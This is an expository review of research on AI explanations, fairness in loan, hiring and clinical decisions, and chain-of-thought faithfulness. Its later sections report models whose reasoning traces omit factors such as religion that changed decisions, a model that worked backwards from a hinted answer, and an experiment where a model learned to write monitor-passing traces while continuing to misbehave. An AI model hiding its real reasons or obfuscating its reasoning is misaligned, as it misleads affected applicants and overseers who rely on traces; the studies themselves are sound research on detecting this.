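A loan officer who sees an explanation might recognise a proxy without any calculation. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), using about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper. The data did not include gender because US law bars lenders from considering it. The researchers added an artificial gender to each record so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They then added a university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

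They trained some models with gender as an input and others with university. All were simple enough that a bar chart of the weights explained them faithfully. Each of 350 participants, recruited online, saw either gender or university in the applicants' profiles, and some also saw the bar charts. Participants judged ten applicants with the help of a model that predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The women's approval rate was 0.67 of the men's. Goyal and colleagues call this ratio parity. A ratio below 0.8 counts as "evidence of adverse impact" under US anti-discrimination law, and the postcode model's ratio is 0.25.

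The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed this test. Some participants who saw universities also learned how strongly each university was associated with women, while the rest read only a general warning about proxies. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows changes in participants' ratings of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale, and in the parity of their own decisions. The university columns use the group that learned about the link with gender, except in the first row, which shows results from before any disclosure. Bold figures are statistically significant.

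| What changed | Gender shown: fairness rating | Gender shown: parity | University shown: fairness rating | University shown: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, before disclosure | **−0.89** | **−0.13** | +0.11 | **−0.10** |
| Disclosure added, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | **−0.42** | +0.06 |
| Disclosure added, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | **−0.66** | **+0.16** |
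| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | **−1.01** | +0.01 | **−0.46** | +0.03 |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed university. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less fair. They lowered the approval rate for women by 13 percentage points in the gender condition and 7 in the university condition, but did not significantly change the rate for men. Some participants adopted the model's assessment of the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

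Once participants with explanations learned about the link between university and gender, they rated the model as less fair and approved 10 percentage points more women. But people who had both explanations and disclosures did not decide significantly more fairly than people who had neither (last row), so the disclosures mostly just undid the harm caused by the explanations.

Disclosure always came in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The participants were also not loan officers. Women in the artificial data repaid less often than men, so approving fewer of them improved accuracy but reduced parity. The experiment shows that explanations made people follow the model's bias more closely, but not how much weight a lender should give to parity.

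### Innocent-looking words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) held a model's recommendations constant and changed only what the explanation highlighted. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short online biographies described a professor or a teacher. One group saw only the AI's recommendations. The other two also saw the most influential words highlighted by LIME.

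The highlights came from two models. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including obvious ones such as "husband" and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies for which the two models made the same recommendations. Eight recommendations were correct. All six errors followed stereotypes: the models classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

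The two models were therefore equally biased on these biographies. Yet participants who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for those who saw gendered words. Across both groups, participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant differences. But the highlights changed whom the errors harmed. Without highlights, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they mistook male professors for teachers. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, whereas highlighting job-related words widened it. People who saw gendered words highlighted were more likely to call a woman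 a professor, whether or not she was one.

Participants in this study trusted the model with the innocent-looking words more, and their decisions became less equal. This is some of the clearest evidence that a low weight on gender doesn't prove a model is fair. The models were wrong unusually often and the participants had no training in recruitment, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real hiring office. People can also deliberately make explanations look innocent, and a lender facing a discrimination complaint has an obvious motive to do so.

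A high weight on a protected feature does not prove that a model is unfair, either. Schoeffer and colleagues cite cases where including such a feature benefited women or Black people. For example, if women with a given criminal record reoffend less often than men with the same record, a model that ignores sex will overestimate the women's risk.

Explanations can instead tell people about bias between groups. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without relevant expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, and adding the charts made decisions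 only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did. The bias figures in the charts also came from a random number generator, so the study doesn't show whether software can produce accurate warnings about bias.

### Worse explanations for some groups

Explanations may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose LIME's simple formula matches 95% of the model's decisions about a majority group and 75% of those about a minority group that makes up a tenth of applicants. The formula matches 93% of decisions overall, but for a quarter of the minority applicants, the explanation comes from a formula that does not reproduce the model's decision.

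In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review more than 300 publications and report that earlier research found systematically lower explanation quality for demographic minorities. They trace such inequalities to unbalanced data, a poor match between the explanation and the model, and differences in how easily people can act on the advice. Because the review summarizes studies that used different methods and measures, it doesn't establish how large the difference would be for any particular lender. An auditor should still measure explanation quality separately for each group, because an average can hide a failure among the people most likely to need an explanation.

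### Tracing a disparity that the statistics have found

Attributions can still help once approval rates have revealed a gap. If a method is complete and uses the same baseline for everyone, the differences between the two groups' average attributions must add up to the gap in the model's average output:

$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_i \bigl(\bar\phi_{i,A} - \bar\phi_{i,B}\bigr)$$

The bars denote averages over group A or group B, and *i* runs over the features. In the postcode example, interventional SHAP gives postcode +50 points for each approved applicant and −50 for each refused one. The average is +30 in group A and −30 in group B, so postcode accounts for the whole 60-point gap. With a more realistic model, an engineer could use the same sum to see whether the gap came mainly from postcode, income or length of employment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*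 (2026) describes a related tool, the Equal Treatment Inspector, which uses Shapley values to check whether a model treats groups alike.

This is a good reason to keep attributions in an audit, but the sum does not predict what will happen if the lender removes postcode. A retrained model might rely on another proxy, such as the applicant's school, and reproduce most of the gap. The engineer would have to retrain the model and count the approvals again.

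The sum also doesn't determine whether the gap is unjust. Popoola and Sheppard note that when groups differ in how often they repay, a model generally cannot satisfy several standard definitions of fairness at once. People's judgments also depend on what they think caused a difference. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 85 participants descriptions of cancer-detection models for two racial groups. Participants usually preferred equal accuracy for both groups. But when they learned that models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy, they often judged it fairer for a joint model to preserve that difference. They were less accepting of the difference when they attributed it to unbalanced data collection.

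Attributions may also suggest unequal treatment that approval rates don't show. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two approved loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Approval rates could be equal even if the model treated every applicant in their groups this way. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is free of such differences, but an engineer who saw one in the attributions could test for it by adding the same amount of debt to applications from both groups and comparing how far the scores fall.

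## Do language models state the real reasons for their decisions?

The invented lender could replace its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and writes its reasons. If an applicant's religion affected the decision, the written reasons could mention it, whereas a SHAP chart could show it only if religion was one of the input columns. But the stated reasons may leave out the deciding factor. Researchers test for this by adding something to the prompt that should be irrelevant. If it changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

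### Planting a hint

The usual version of the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Count how many of the reasoning traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

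If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the traces acknowledge it, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In one of their experiments, the prompt began with example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the answer in that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, but gave detailed reasons for whichever answer the model had picked, including wrong ones.

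Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

### Newer models and different hints

Those two models date from early 2025, and their rates do not describe the models of late 2026. The rates may not be reliable even for those two models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1, one of these models, had a rate of 74.8%, or 94.8% when the same traces were classified in a second way. To explain the difference from the earlier study, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the AI judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

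An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model, so comparisons within one study are more informative. Across the 12 models, Young found rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear relationship to model size. The kind of hint mattered about as much. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about their own previous answer only 35.5%.

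A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender that sends applicants only the final answer could leave out a reason recorded in its own logs.

Models increasingly work as agents that search files and emails, so an influence on their decisions may come from outside the user's message. Suppose the lender's model looks through a loan officer's emails and finds that she dislikes lending to freelancers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested such cases on 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt revealed a preference, for example for liberal or conservative politics, either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned. The preference was either stated outright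 or left for the model to infer.

Their measure is stricter than a mention of the cue. The trace has to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. The share of all answers that follow the cue without such a record is

$$\text{unstated adoption} = \text{share that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record the decision})$$

If half of all answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision, 30% of all answers follow it silently.

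All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool or they had to infer it than when it was in the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unstated adoption by at most 7 points. Some of the traces that left out the cue were probably accurate, because each preference had two opposite sides and an answer could match the cue by chance. That makes the size of unstated adoption uncertain, but it does not easily explain why every model recorded the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when the same text was in a document.

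### A right answer and a wrong account of it

Researchers can detect omissions in a model's explanation with hint tests or by examining its internal activity. Barez and colleagues recount how Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Part of the internal activity worked like a lookup table, with a pattern for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write 5, carry the 1, then add the tens. The answer was correct and the method it described works, but the explanation left out the lookup table.

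In another example, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. A reader would have taken 0.8 for a calculated result.

Models' self-reports can also change while the task stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. They could use a tool that was described as restoring a neutral state but had no effect on the task. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. The wording may have altered some internal state that the ratings tracked, but the ratings did not indicate progress on the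 task.

### Unstated reasons in loans, hiring and admissions

Exam questions with planted answers are a long way from a loan application. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that influence realistic decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. They tested seven models on 2,500 loan applications, 1,336 pairs of a CV and a job description, and 1,500 university applications. The loan and university files were synthetic. The method is a form of direct testing in which language models also choose what to test:

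1. The software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and shows three from each group to a language model, which proposes factors that might matter. It does not see any of the decisions.
2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. A quality check discards factors whose edits also change something else. It removed 42% of the candidates.
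3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. If more than 30% of those responses cite the factor as a reason, the software drops it, because the influence is not hidden.
5. A statistical test checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction.

The last step rests on a simple idea. If a factor has no effect, it should turn refusals into approvals about as often as it turns approvals into refusals. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *D*<sup>+</sup> the number in which only the version with the stronger factor succeeds, and *D*<sup>−</sup> the number in which only the other version does. The size of the effect is

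$$\Delta = \frac{D^{+} - D^{-}}{n}$$

The software demands stronger evidence the more factors it tests, since some would otherwise pass by luck.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused, but found that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved. It didn't cite religion in either case. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, so most refusal letters based on its reasoning would give no sign that religion affected the decision.

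Gender and race had effects of similar size. The table counts only effects that the models largely left unstated.

| Task | Gender effect, favouring women | Race or ethnicity effect, favouring minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 models, 2.8 to 5.1 points | 5 of 7 models, 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | 5 of 7 models, 1.5 to 2.8 points | 2 of 7 models, 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 models, 2.6 to 6.0 points | 4 of 7 models, 2.6 to 5.8 points |

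Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other features of the files. The hiring task also covered only software engineering. Some of the smaller effects are uncertain. All of them passed the statistical test, but about a third had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

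The search also found effects that a standard audit of race and gender would miss. Three models favoured loan applicants whose English seemed more proficient, two favoured a formal tone, and one favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish although the job description did not mention languages. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of this kind and let the user decide whether it is unfair.

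Many other factors, such as international experience and how close a candidate lived to the job, did not count as hidden because the models cited them. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, the filter removed 87% of the factors proposed for Grok, and no hidden effects remained.

That result is less reassuring because the filter also counts denials as mentions. If a model writes that an applicant's heritage is irrelevant to the loan, the software may record heritage as mentioned and drop it. A model could therefore pass as transparent even if its decisions depended on race and its reasoning denied this.

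The method partly solves the problem of finding a bias that nobody suspects, because a language model proposes the factors to test instead of a person. Any factor the model fails to propose goes untested. To check the rest of the process, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases, some of them secretly, and the software found 85% of the secret ones. The effects found in the main study are evidence that stated reasons can hide what influenced a decision. However, newer models have since replaced all seven that were tested, so a lender would have to run the test again on the model it uses.

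### Is a reasoning trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is not enough to explain a decision unless someone verifies it. They don't expect a trace to record every calculation, only to identify the factors that mattered and describe correctly how they led to the answer. They set four conditions for this. The loan examples are invented:

| Condition | Requirement | A loan trace that fails |
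|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a stated step would change the conclusion | It cites a short time in the job, but the model would have refused however long the applicant had worked there |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion really results from the stated reasoning | The refusal was already fixed, and the argument was added to justify it |
| Completeness | The trace discloses every critical factor | It discusses debt and leaves out religion |
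| Soundness | The reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or law | It gets the monthly repayment wrong |

The fourth condition, soundness, fits badly with the others because it concerns whether the decision was any good. If a model refuses people because of an arithmetic mistake, a faithful trace should contain the mistake. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. The first three alone make a better definition of faithfulness.

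Hint tests mainly reveal failures of completeness and dependence. Failures of relevance show up when a trace contains an error that doesn't affect the answer. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the 13 must have come from something outside the text.

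The paper attributes these gaps partly to how language models are built. Models process many things in parallel, but a trace is a single line of text that can follow only one route. Several routes may also lead to the same answer. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar problems at the same time. Deleting "12 × 12 = 144" from the trace would not change the answer, because another route would still produce 12. Much of the evidence for this account comes from small models. The account also explains why traces are likely to be incomplete better than it explains why they would leave out the factor that decided the case.

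Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on the technique from April 2024 to June 2025 to find out how often researchers rely on traces as explanations. They had GPT-4o read extracts and sort the papers by how much each depended on the traces being faithful. In 217 papers (21.7%), a method or safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI, 14 of 37 on autonomous systems, and 3 of 13 on law and finance. The last group is too small for firm conclusions, and the survey covers research papers, not products on sale.

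### Incomplete or untrue?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of this argument. They object that hint tests treat an omission as a false statement. A trace that leaves out the professor's opinion may still describe reasoning that the model used.

The standard test, run on three small models, classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. Two other tests were then applied to the traces that had failed. One replaces the whole trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other alters the model so that it "unlearns" a single step of the reasoning, then makes the same check. The results varied by model, but for some models more than half of the failed traces passed one of these tests. A further analysis found that part of a hint's influence could pass through a trace that never mentioned the hint.

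In the loan example, the sentence about religion may have changed how the model described the debt ratio, and that description may then have determined the decision. If so, the trace would meet the condition of dependence but not completeness, because it would leave out that sentence's influence. Nobody has tested this. The answer would matter more to an engineer trying to repair the model than to the applicant, who would be missing the same fact either way.

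Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 traces per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* traces would mention it:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of traces that switched to the hinted answer and *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability with 16 traces was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it and below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares beside the answers, extra traces made little difference.

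They read the increase as a sign that the traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the probability of at least one mention rises with *k* even when mentions are rare. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces will mention it about 89% of the time. An applicant receives one explanation, so she would learn about the hint 13% of the time. The reply shows that failing the hint test doesn't prove that a trace is made up, but it offers much weaker support for trusting the trace as an account of why a particular person was refused.

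### Reading traces to catch misconduct

A reasoning trace that is too incomplete to explain one decision can still help someone who reads thousands of traces. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that traces don't need to be fully faithful for most practical purposes. It focuses instead on whether a reader can detect particular kinds of behaviour from the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's traces can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and final answers alone.

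In the religion example, suppose an auditor reads 20 of the responses in which that sentence flipped the decision, and each has a 12.4% chance of citing religion. She has about a 93% chance of finding at least one that does, even though most of the applicants would see no mention of religion in their own responses. In practice her task would be harder, because she would not know which decisions had flipped. A mention of religion would not prove that it had affected the decision, but it would give her a hypothesis to test.

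This use of traces depends on models continuing to write down what influences them. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for traces that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such traces while continuing to misbehave. For this reason, OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on traces. Even so, its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A monitoring result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

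People could also judge the stated reasons as arguments, without asking what caused the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a medical model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Likewise, a loan officer could check whether an applicant's income covers the repayments. This approach works well for catching factual errors but badly for the two versions of the loan application, because a reasonable officer might accept either argument about the debt ratio and would see the unfairness only by comparing the two decisions. The paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

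### Training models to disclose their reasons

If traces leave out influences because training doesn't reward including them, a different reward might help. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this on two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

In one example of the method, a model answers a question about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Its answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the word had not changed the answer, a faithful explanation should leave it out. The model receives a reward of 1 when its explanation follows this rule and 0 otherwise. The inserted word changes the answer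 in half of the examples, so a model that always mentioned it would earn no more than one that never did.

The researchers measured success as the correlation between whether inserted text influenced a model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. Before training, the correlation was near zero. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with inserted words, and 0.664 and 0.607 with inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer. If the two kinds of mistake (mentioning text that had no influence and omitting text that did) are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that mention and influence match in 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, where the highest correlation was 0.691.

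A simpler kind of training taught models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. Their answers improved, but they still failed to mention the influence when they explained their decisions.

The paper reports the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training on inserted opinions, which looks like a copying error. Cheah and colleagues also determined which insertions were influential only once, before training. The models' decisions may then have shifted to fit those labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure.

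Training a model to disclose one kind of influence also did little to make it disclose the other. Llama reached only 0.178 on opinions after training on inserted words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. *CRoS* (2026) uses a different reward and gives examples in which its model mentions a misleading hint, while a model trained with a rival method follows the hint without mentioning it. Those hints were also planted. A lender can reward a model for disclosing influences that the lender knows how to insert. But religion, tone and fluency in English affected the loan decisions without anyone planting them, and neither study tested whether its training would make a model disclose influences like these.

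## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's errors?

Even an incomplete explanation could help a loan officer reject a bad recommendation, for example by listing a debt that the applicant has already repaid. That would fulfill the second early promise about explanations, that they help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

Testing this promise requires separate counts for right and wrong advice. Let *q* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a<sub>R</sub>* the share of right answers that people accept, and *a<sub>W</sub>* the share of wrong answers that they accept, which measures overreliance. If people can only accept or reject each answer, the share of their judgements that are correct is

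$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

Suppose the lender's model is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes officers 10 percentage points more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. They gain 9 points of accuracy by accepting more right recommendations and lose 1 point by accepting more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rises by 8 points even though they catch fewer errors. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that the explanation helped officers tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

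### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by testing clinicians with biased models as well as a standard one. Their study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), gave an online survey to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The survey described patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

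The participants diagnosed the first two patients alone, with 73.0% accuracy. For the next six, they also saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. A standard model scored three of these patients, and deliberately biased models scored the other three. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia for patients over 80, and another overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

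The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well as scores. A map appeared whenever a score reached 50. They meant the fault to be obvious. For the age bias, they trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of the resulting maps, which highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

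The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model improved it, and the heat maps did little to limit the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the fault and stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. They also chose the correct treatment only 55.1% of the time with a biased model, whether or not they saw heat maps, compared with 70.3% when working alone.

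A heat map that highlights the bones shows that the score contains little information about whether the patient has pneumonia, so the best response is to ignore the score and diagnose the patient as usual. Clinicians who did this every time would have returned to their usual accuracy of about 73%, but those with heat maps reached only about 64%.

The maps may have been useful even with biased models. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model are also uncertain, because the two confidence intervals overlap for about two-thirds of their length.

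The study was also conducted through an online survey rather than in a hospital ward, and it included no radiologists, who have more practice reading chest X-rays. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know a model could be systematically biased, so better-informed clinicians might have made more use of the maps. On the other hand, biases in real products are rarely this blatant.

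### Specialists reading scans

Researchers led by Jin and Fatehi asked 35 neurosurgeons, who knew such images well, to grade brain tumours called gliomas from 25 MRI scans. The study's AI model was 88.0% accurate on a public dataset. To explain its predictions, the researchers compared how truthfully 16 common methods described the model and chose SmoothGrad heat maps.

The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875 (35 people each reading 25 scans). Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heat maps, 31% were changes for the worse.

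With the AI's help, the neurosurgeons became about as accurate as the AI itself. There is little sign that they combined their own knowledge with the heat maps to correct its mistakes, but they had few chances to do so, because a model that is 88% accurate would get only about three of 25 scans wrong. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of heat maps in general than about their value for catching errors.

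Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six deliberately tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

In one of the two studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the researchers added more detailed explanations. In the other, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had included cases that it misclassified. The review also describes a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, but excludes it from the main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce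 the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions.

Results from real clinics conflict. When 45 emergency doctors received an accurate model's predictions and heat maps during routine work on COVID-19 chest X-rays, they did not change their diagnoses. A study at three other centres reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. Most of this research is weak, because the median study had ten clinicians and about 60% of studies had a high risk of bias.

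Ud Din and colleagues think that similar cases and counterfactuals work better than heat maps because they make clinicians compare alternatives. The evidence for this is weak. In the best study, which had 118 participants, counterfactuals scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and people can trust and be satisfied with an explanation that does not help them find errors.

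*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The results are averaged over many tasks and kinds of explanation, so they do not rule out a benefit in particular cases. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before companies began showing users the reasoning traces of language models.

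### Explanations from language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested those newer explanations on people who could rarely check the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were correct. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement.

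Participants saw one of five things, with 25 people in each group:

- the answer alone
- the answer and DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a short summary of that trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

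The paper's figures do not support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The last column below is the first figure minus the second, so a higher number means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

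| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with any kind of explanation than with none. Full traces did as well as two-sided explanations on this measure, because people accepted many more right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points.

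Palod and colleagues also calculate what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were actually wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-q)\,a_W}{q\,a_R + (1-q)\,a_W}$$

Half of the answers were wrong, so a person who accepted everything would score 50%. False trust was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with a one-sided explanation, 41.9% with a full trace and 40.9% with a two-sided explanation. The paper claims that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but both figures are lower. The paper suggests in a footnote that people who saw no explanation did badly because they knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That is probably true, but it means the explanations gave people some help.

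All of these differences could be due to chance or nearly so. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. For two groups of that size, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} \approx 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

People accepted wrong answers 7.3 points less often with the two-sided explanation than with no explanation, a difference about half the size of that margin. Even the 11.1-point gap between the two-sided and one-sided explanations is smaller than the margin. The real margin is wider, because the formula treats four judgements by the same person as independent. The researchers would have needed at least 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 7.3 points.

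Acceptance of right answers was 14.6 points higher with full traces, the largest difference in the table. This difference would just pass a standard significance test if all the judgements were independent. It is therefore the best-supported effect in the study, and the paper's conclusion treats it as a danger.

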